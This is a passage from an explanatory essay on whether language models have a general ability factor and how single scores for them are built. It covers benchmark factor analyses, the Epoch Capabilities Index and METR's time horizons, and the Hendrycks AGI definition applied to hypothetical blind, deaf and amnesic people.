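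Part of the gain may also come from better weighting of the benchmarks rather than from measuring additional abilities. The average gives all eleven benchmarks equal weight. Even if a single general factor explained every correlation, the best prediction would give more weight to the benchmarks with high loadings, and using three factors lets the weights vary. Zhu did try the first factor by itself, but it accounted for only 11% of the variation in the hidden scores. That is so much worse than the simple average that the factor was probably a poor measure of general ability.

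Krumdick and colleagues provide better evidence for several abilities, because they compared their method with a fitted statistical model that assumes a single ability and gives some questions more weight than others. They collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method gives each language model a general ability, which affects its answers to every question, and several more specific ones. Using a new language model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, the method predicted that model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The single-ability model was less accurate. Since their method still includes a general ability, the result supports adding specific abilities to the general one rather than replacing it.

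These results don't show that economic benchmarks are special. In Zhu's study, three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and the average gain across all eight was slightly larger, at 0.048. Also, when Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three were always among the predictors. Zhu would have had to hide all four at once to learn whether the group as a whole adds anything.

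The two tests can disagree because a second factor can improve predictions slightly and still be too small to pass parallel analysis. Zhu attributes this partly to the small number of configurations. But a larger sample might not have changed the number of factors found, because even with unlimited data the threshold for the second eigenvalue would fall only to 1, and the value in the original scores was 0.91.

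For most purposes, the average is a good guide to the scores a model would get on a similar benchmark. Its typical error in Zhu's data was 0.47 standard deviations, or about 7 points on an IQ-like scale, compared with about 11 points for people. The average can also predict people's opinions of a model. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. The plain average of a model's task scores correlated with its rating at about 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the average of its eight factor scores. But they had ratings for only 13 models, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

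Predictions that are good on average can still be wrong for a particular model. Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than predicted from Zhu's three factors. Maimon and colleagues found two models with almost identical Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, but very different factor scores.

### Model size and release date

Unlike people, language models come in sizes that their developers choose. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and larger models tend to do better on most tasks. Scores on two benchmarks could therefore correlate simply because larger models do better on both.

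Kearns compared language models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning problems such as detecting sarcasm and following objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each task's scores from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

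Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. When he added size to the analysis and put the scores on a different scale, the largest factor's share fell to 41%.

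But the share also fell to 41% when he changed only the scale and left size out. The change stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, where a percentage score has little room to move. When Zhu made a similar change, the largest factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. How dominant the general factor appears therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for it. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence about size, because Kearns correlated the models' ranks, which stay the same when the scale is stretched.

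Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. It accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Suppose it also accounts for half of the variation in each of two benchmarks whose scores rise over time. Those scores would correlate at 0.5 even if nothing else connected them. If they correlated at 0.79, the correlation among models released on the same day would be (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.58.

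After Zhu adjusted for release date, the largest factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the threshold of 15 that Zhu had set in advance. Its 95% interval ran from −5 to 33, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24 points.

A separate analysis of 409 configurations shows that much of the general factor is a difference between generations. Zhu grouped the configurations by factor score using several methods, and each method produced two groups. One contained 302 mostly older configurations, with a median release date of September 2025 and an average of 13.7 on Artificial Analysis's index. The other contained 107 newer ones, with a median date of March 2026 and an average of 37.1.

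The general factor can be real even if it follows model size or release date. Larger and newer models may do better on many tasks because they are more capable, and adjusting for size or date would then remove real differences in ability. Spearman faced a similar choice when he corrected his schoolboys' examination places for age. The older boys did know more Latin, but he wanted to know which abilities went together among boys of the same age. The adjusted correlations are more relevant to someone choosing between two models released in the same month, but judging whether this year's models are better than last year's requires the unadjusted scores.

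### Training data and work on particular benchmarks

Differences in training data could also make scores rise together. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, but a developer with more or better text will probably improve its model's scores in history, law and science at once. The scores would then correlate because one set of data contains many kinds of knowledge, much as each of Thomson's bonds could contribute to many tests.

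Scores can also correlate when no ability contributes to more than one benchmark. Three developers might each buy separate training data for mathematics, law and programming, with each kind of data improving only its own subject. If the richest developer spends $10 million on each subject, the second $5 million and the third $1 million, their models will rank in the same order on all three benchmarks, and a factor analysis will find a perfect general factor. But that factor will reflect the developers' budgets, and improving one of the models at mathematics would not improve it at law.

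Popular benchmarks make this more likely, because developers know which scores buyers will look at and can prepare for all of them together. Kearns also describes *contamination*, when benchmark questions appear in the training data and a model can memorise the answers. If newer training data contain questions from several older benchmarks, scores on all of them can rise without improvement in ability. He adds that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, so the published models are not a random sample of the models they have built.

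The evidence does not show how much each of these causes contributes. All the studies compare finished models. As with people, it would be more informative to change one ability and then test the others. Researchers could train some copies of a model on extra mathematics, leave other copies alone, and test both groups on law and programming. If the extra mathematics improved the other scores, the subjects would share something within the model. If it did not, budgets and preparation for benchmarks would be more plausible explanations.

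### Why the general factor in AI need not be the human one

Finding a general factor in people and another in language models does not show that the two factors are the same. Cars and runners can both have a general factor of speed, for different reasons. Maimon and colleagues describe their comparison between models and human test-takers as mathematical, not cognitive. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model failed in Ilić and Gignac's data, which is some evidence that the two factors differ.

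Haznitrama and colleagues looked for differences more directly by giving ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use with people. One was based on Raven's matrices. In another, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player has to work out an unstated rule for matching cards and notice when it changes. In the third, a test of spatial working memory, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen any box unnecessarily. Eleven people took the last two tests, and nine took a new version of Raven's that used text instead of pictures.

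A model's average on the three new tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven ordinary benchmarks, so the new tests partly measured the same general factor. But the picture version of Raven's correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Among people, such a low correlation between Raven's and other tests would be very surprising. The estimate comes from at most ten models, so it is very imprecise, and the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7.

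People and models found different things difficult. People solved about 81% of the picture puzzles in an earlier study, but only about 44% of the text puzzles in this one. Models tended to do better with text. In the search for tokens, people made more mistakes when they had to remember which boxes they had opened. The models received a full record of their earlier moves every time, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. When the researchers added text to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1, so apparently it could do the search but had trouble reading the state of the boxes from an image.

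The researchers also checked whether the conditions that were harder for people were harder for each model. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched one another. The other eight models' correlations with people were near zero or negative. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may match people more closely, since the two exceptions were among the strongest of the ten. But the result shows that models can differ from people in what is difficult for them while their benchmark scores still produce a strong general factor.

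A model's score on the general factor also has no fixed relation to human ability. The score measures how far the model is above or below the average of the models in the sample, which is set to zero. A model two standard deviations above that average could be far better or far worse than most people, and finding out which requires giving people the same tasks.

An ability that every model lacks cannot affect the general factor, just as an ability that all of Spearman's boys had equally could not. Haznitrama and colleagues had to resend the whole history of a game at every turn because the models, a little like H.M., kept no memory of it. If every model on a leaderboard lacks lasting memory, the first factor could account for 79% or even 99% of the variation in scores, and the scores would still not show that this ability was missing.

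## Single scores for AI models: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark no longer shows which of them is better, so researchers turn to harder ones, on which older models would all score close to zero. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may therefore have no informative benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give every model a single capability number even when the models took different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index. It justifies using one number much as Spearman did, by the correlations between tests. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73.

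### One number for each model and two for each benchmark

The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. More capable models score higher, but the curve levels off as it approaches 100%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise near 50%.

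Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. On WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)), or 59%. The same calculation gives 72% on ARC-AGI. A model with an index of 140 would score higher on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (24%), even though their difficulty is the same.

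Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from benchmark scores. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a computer adjust them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that took different benchmarks can still be compared if a third model took both. For example, if one benchmark is easy and the other is hard, the third model's scores help show how much they differ in difficulty. Epoch AI now fits the same curve with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each number.

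The fit also determines how much each benchmark counts. Suppose we had only two scores for a model, 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The first score alone would give an index of 140, and the second would give 150. The value with the smallest squared error across both is about 148, because ARC-AGI's steeper curve makes its score more informative about capability. The index is therefore a compensatory composite, but its weights don't reflect how much anyone values the abilities. The weights also depend on how researchers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

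### Zero, unit and equal gaps

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged. The unit is arbitrary too. If we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve all the slopes, the model's capability goes from 150 to 300, WeirdML's difficulty becomes 290.8 and its slope becomes 0.04. The expected score is still 59%, because 0.04 × 9.2 is still 0.368.

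Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 66% higher. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 on this second scale, which makes GPT-5 only 19% higher. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the zero is a convention.

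Equal gaps on the index are more meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point gain anywhere on the scale multiplies a model's odds on WeirdML (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by about 2.2, and its odds on ARC-AGI by about 8. This holds for real models only if one capability number is enough to predict their scores and the formula's curve matches how those scores rise with capability.

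Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the logistic curve, so the data do not show which shape is right. The choice affects how large an improvement appears. Suppose one model raises its score on a benchmark from 50% to 60% and another raises its score from 85% to 95%. These gains are equal on the straight line, but the second is about three times as large on the logistic curve. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that modelling assumptions set the intervals of the Epoch index, as they do for IQ. That seems right, although the data limit which assumptions are workable. One curve, shifted and stretched, has to fit dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty, and many changes to the intervals would make the fit worse.

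The size of the gaps matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI estimated that the best index value rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Ho and colleagues found a similar change, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. However, when they simulated data with no acceleration, their method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They point out that METR's time horizon, which uses a different scale, also suggests faster progress from 2024, and this agreement is better evidence than the index alone.

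People's impressions of progress don't always match the gaps in score. In an analysis that included older models, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about 0.6, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that their estimates for early models rest on few scores. Users may also care about something other than success on benchmarks, which is what the index measures.

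### What the newest values leave out

Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, gives it an index of 167, 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Small differences between models are less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so the intervals overlap.

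Ho and colleagues chose, for simplicity, to assume that one number describes everything a model can do, though they write that this "is of course not the case". The assumption still works well for many purposes. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. When they repeated the fit 100 times with some benchmarks left out at random, the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases.

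Some of the errors are systematic, though. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where pictures were taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across the whole data set using principal component analysis, as Zhu had. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", gave positive weights to four benchmarks in which models carry out many steps on a computer or in a game, and negative weights to understanding video, predicting simple physics from pictures,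 and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models. Relative to their general capability, Claude models were strong at coding and other long tasks but weak at vision and mathematics.

The second component is weaker evidence than this neat grouping suggests. It was only slightly larger than one that might appear in random data. Burnham also had to fill in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models, which could make similar models look even more alike.

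Burnham asks whether the large first component is "deep", reflecting one underlying ability, or "contingent", reflecting separate work on many abilities, as in the example of the three developers' training budgets. He thinks the second component slightly favours the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He proposes testing models on something unusual that their developers could not have prepared for, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

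More recent results suggest that Claude's relative weakness in mathematics is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still score higher in software engineering than on the general index. But the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, a smaller gap than for earlier Claude models.

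These comparisons use separate indexes for single subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. The subject indexes can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics or at software, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

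A specialised model can get a low general index despite being very good in its own field, much as a person with one savant skill can have an ordinary IQ. The difficulties also reflect what is hard for AI models on average, which may be easy for people, so an index of 167 does not show whether a model is above or below human level.

### Putting groups of people on the same scale

In September 2026 another group of researchers published a version of the index that included people. They added nine groups of people as test-takers, using scores from published human baselines. The seven main groups were average people, skilled generalists (educated people working outside their own field), experts, committees of each, and top performers. The other two were high-school students.

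A single scale could not fit the scores of both people and models. Average people scored 77% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark that was hard for many models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored 95%. If each test-taker has one capability number, people cannot be clearly ahead on the first benchmark and models clearly ahead on the second, however difficult each benchmark is. The researchers did fit a single scale after leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, but that scale gave no weight to some of the abilities in which people were strongest.

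Their main version instead gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability (λ₁ to λ₄), a difficulty, d, and a score that guessing alone would earn, c:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

If the weighted abilities equal the difficulty on a four-option exam, the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. This rule is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a non-compensatory rule, under which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but they could not get a stable answer.

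The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most. They ran the calculation ten times, reaching one solution in six runs and another in four.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in six runs | Best AI models in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts | Below average people |
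| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and hard mathematics | Above every group | Almost the same |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing every group |
| Older question-answering | Reading and general-knowledge questions | Below every group | Further below every group |

The last row gives little information about current models, because nobody had tested the newest ones on the benchmarks that define that axis. On the science axis, every model since 2023, including some that clearly could not do a scientist's job, scored above every human group. The researchers concluded that the science benchmarks reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.

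The disagreement between the runs is serious because the two solutions described the scores equally well. Their placements of the human groups differed by an average of 2.7 units on the agentic axis, enough to change whether the best models appear to match skilled generalists or to be about to overtake committees of experts. The six-to-four split does not mean that the first solution has a 60% chance of being right, since where a run ends can depend on where it starts. In the six runs that reached the first solution, the trend on the fluid intelligence axis would take the best models past experts in spring 2027 and past top performers by mid-2028. The other four runs would change such dates by months or years.

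One reason for the instability is that the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, an average of about six scores each. Without further assumptions, different runs produced different sets of four axes, so the researchers assumed that each new release in a family of models would probably be better than the last. They also required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees to be at least as good as their members. With both assumptions, the runs produced consistent axes, and the four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did. This is good evidence that one number is not enough to describe people and models together, but the evidence about where people belong on each axis is much weaker.

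### Who is in a human tier

The scores for each human tier, as the researchers call these groups, come from different people, although the tier appears as a single test-taker. The average person's 12 scores include the results of online workers on ARC-AGI, nine people on a test of trick questions, and three volunteers on a test of simple physics. On one set of mathematics problems, the expert score (90%) came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the skilled generalist's score (40%) came from a computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics. In finance and law, the score for a committee of experts was the rate at which experts agreed with one another, which doesn't measure how well they did the work.

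Combining people in this way can create a profile that none of them has. On GPQA Diamond, biology experts scored 83% on the biology questions and chemistry experts scored 83% on the chemistry questions, so the expert tier gets 83% on both. But people with doctorates in other fields scored only about 22% on either subject, so a typical biologist might get 83% in biology and 22% in chemistry, an average of about 53%. A model that scored 70% on both would be below the expert tier in each subject. A typical biologist or chemist would also beat it in their own subject, but would have a lower average.

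Both comparisons can be useful. A hospital that can consult a specialist in any field might want to know whether a model matches the tier, while someone with one colleague to ask would learn more from a comparison with real individuals. Comparing a model with the tier can't show whether it is more capable than an individual expert, because no single expert has the tier's scores.

The requirement that experts be at least as good as generalists on every axis adds to the problem, because the data may not show this for some abilities. A chemist's training, for example, gives no obvious advantage in puzzles made of coloured grids. With so few scores, the requirement partly determines the experts' position on the fluid intelligence axis.

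### Measuring capability in human working time

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes a single number that is easier to interpret. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is how long skilled people take to do the task. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025, using mainly software tasks. They timed people on the tasks, had models attempt the same ones, and fitted a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer:

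chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The formula has the same shape as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. Epoch AI estimates difficulty from AI models' results, whereas METR measures it by timing people.

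Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. It has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one. The longest task it can complete 80% of the time, its *80% time horizon*, takes people about 12 minutes. If β were higher, the two horizons would be closer together.

The choice of success rate can change which model ranks higher. In late 2025, METR initially estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Claude's 80% horizon was shorter, at 27 minutes compared with 32. Someone who can check the work and try again might therefore prefer Claude, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might be better for short tasks that need to succeed the first time. These estimates are uncertain, however, and the gap between 27 and 32 minutes is small.

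Ho and colleagues found that the two scores agree fairly well. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. For GPT-5, which scores 2.65 on their capability scale, the line gives a horizon of e^(3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58), or about 181 minutes. METR estimated 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

The two measures can still differ on particular models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost identical values on the Epoch index, 150.0 and 149.9, but in METR's January table Opus had a horizon of 320 minutes, about 50% longer than GPT-5's. METR's tasks are mainly about software, and Claude models tend to do better at software than their general index suggests. METR later corrected a modelling problem that had raised the values for recent models by at most 20%.

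The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine benchmarks. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. When they had to operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. A model with a 100-minute horizon for programming might have a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes for office software. METR had less direct data on how long people took on some of these benchmarks, but timing errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

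People take different amounts of time to do the same task, so a model's time horizon depends on whose time is used. Suppose a programmer who knows a piece of software can fix a fault in 30 minutes, and an equally skilled programmer who is new to it needs three hours. A model that fixes such faults half the time has a horizon of 30 minutes by the first person's time and three hours by the second's. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model takes, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work for only three hours.

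METR's time-horizon estimates have reached the limit of its tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond them, and the estimate depends heavily on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, GPT-6 Astra, which scores 17 points above GPT-5, would have a horizon of about 38 hours, which METR's current tasks could not confirm.

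## Tests of human-level AI applied to people with disabilities

Neither the Epoch index nor METR's time horizon has a point at which an AI model reaches human level. Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues proposed one in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and score AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Many of the tasks come from or resemble tests for people, so we can estimate what a person with a disability would score.

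### How the score works

The test has ten domains, which the researchers adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points and consists of tasks worth one to four points each.

| Domain | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
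| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Visual puzzles, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, answering questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing and creating images | 0 | 4 |
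| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In the memory storage tests, the examiner shows the model material such as a short story or several faces with names. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the examiner asks about it in a new session, with internet search and other tools turned off. Neither model scored any points. In memory retrieval, both models did well at listing ideas quickly but scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts.

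In August 2026 the researchers' web page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models. GPT-6 Astra scores well above GPT-5 on the Epoch index, but the index doesn't show which domains have improved, so it's unclear whether Astra would still get zero for memory storage.

People who do well on reasoning puzzles tend to do well on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI systems, so they weight the ten domains equally rather than assume that some matter more. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychological theory supplies the list of domains, but researchers still have to choose the weights, the rule for combining scores, and the conditions for testing memory.

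Researchers also have to choose which domains to include. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a version of the human model by Hendrycks's co-author Kevin McGrew has 16 broad abilities, and the AGI test leaves out six physical or sensory ones. The test gives sight and hearing a domain each but omits smell and touch, so someone who has lost their sense of smell loses no points.

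A score of 100% is also well above what most people would get. Four points depend on puzzles like Raven's matrices, where the lower half of the population gets no points and only the top tenth get all four. Another 16 points, for speed and for producing ideas quickly, require doing at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. About half of such adults would fall short on any one of these tasks, so on average they would lose about eight points. The researchers say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes 100% as the human level, which is too simple. For the same reason, 57% does not mean that GPT-5 has 57% of an ordinary adult's abilities.

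### Blindness, deafness and amnesia

Suppose three people would each score 100% if they did not have a disability. The first has been blind from birth and uses a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud. The second is deaf, reads and writes English fluently, and does not speak. The third completed a full education and recently developed severe amnesia like H.M.'s. Hendrycks and colleagues did not design their test to rank people, so the scores below only illustrate how its rule works.

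The blind person loses all 10 points for visual processing, four for visual working memory, and one for a task that requires watching and listening at once. They also lose two of the four points for puzzles like Raven's, because half of those puzzles use pictures rather than words. They lose one point each for naming objects in a slideshow, sketching designs, remembering a diagram, moving a mouse pointer and recognising famous faces. Their total score is 78%.

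The deaf person scores 86%. They lose the 10 points for auditory processing, two for remembering sounds, one on the task that combines watching and listening, and one on popular culture, because some of those questions involve songs.

The person with amnesia loses the 10 points for memory storage. They would probably also lose a point for answering questions about a film up to three hours long, because they would have forgotten the beginning by the end, which leaves 89%. They might have lost a point for current affairs too, but this is one of the few tasks that allow an internet search.

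| Domain | Blind person | Deaf person | Person with amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Working memory | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Long-term memory storage | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
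| Speed | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **78** | **86** | **89** |

The person with amnesia scores highest, although they would probably need the most help in daily life. H.M., who had amnesia, could not find his way to the bathroom, while Morin, who was blind, worked as a mathematician. The order depends on how the domains are weighted. If memory storage had more than about 20% of the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the blind person would score higher than the person with amnesia.

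The scores also depend on how the examiner presents the tasks. The blind person could solve the picture puzzles if they were drawn in raised lines, learn the layout of a room by walking around it instead of watching a video, name objects by touch, and remember a diagram they had felt. These changes would recover five points and bring the score to 83%. If the deaf person could use sign language in the tests of understanding speech and holding a conversation, they would recover seven points and score 93%.

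The test leaves out motor skills, but some of its tasks still depend on movement. Someone as severely paralysed as Stephen Hawking would lose at least 18 points. Three are for a natural-sounding voice, which Hawking's speech synthesiser did not produce. Six are for producing ideas or drawings quickly, usually within 60 seconds. The other nine are for speed, where he could have earned only the point for reading. Hawking could have thought of many uses for a pencil in a minute, but he could not have told the examiner all of them in time.

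These results would be a serious objection to a test of human intelligence, but they are a weaker objection to a test for machines, especially because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains. Their example is an AI system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which they say would be severely limited by "a form of 'amnesia'". The third person has almost exactly this profile. The total is best understood as the share of a long list of adult abilities that a system has at a high human standard, with little outside help. It is useful for finding a system's weaknesses, but it does not identify the point at which a system becomes intelligent.

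### Counting one zero against the whole score

Some critics think the total score is too lenient. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing from one session to the next, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare an artificial mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. If that comparison is right, adding up the ten scores is the wrong way to measure a system's ability, because a high score in one area can offset a very low score in another.

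Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of stricter rules called *generalised means*. For *n* scores, s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. For someone who scores 90 and 20 on two abilities, the average is 55, the geometric mean is 42, and the harmonic mean (*p* = −1) is 33.

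The geometric mean of ten domain scores is the tenth root of their product, so GPT-4, GPT-5 and all three of our imaginary people would get zero.

Fourati nevertheless reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. This is because the calculation replaces a zero with a very small number, one millionth of full marks. The choice of that number largely determines the answer. With the domain scores in the table above, one thousandth would give GPT-5 31%, one millionth 15% and one billionth 8%. (Fourati worked from a total of 58% for GPT-5, which explains the difference between 15% and 16%.)

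To avoid relying on a single value of *p*, Fourati averages the results for all values between −1 and 1. This integrated score is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The same calculation can be applied to the three people.

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Integrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 24 |
| Blind person | 78 | 0 | 33 |
| Deaf person | 86 | 0 | 36 |
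| Person with amnesia | 89 | 0 | 38 |

Someone with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get an integrated score of only 38%. Fourati argues that people with extremely uneven abilities tend to have functional impairments. That was true of H.M., but his difficulties in daily life did not stop him from reasoning well. Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 got about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's integrated score of 24% than to its average. This is weak support for the integrated score, because the percentage of puzzles solved and a score across ten domains measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

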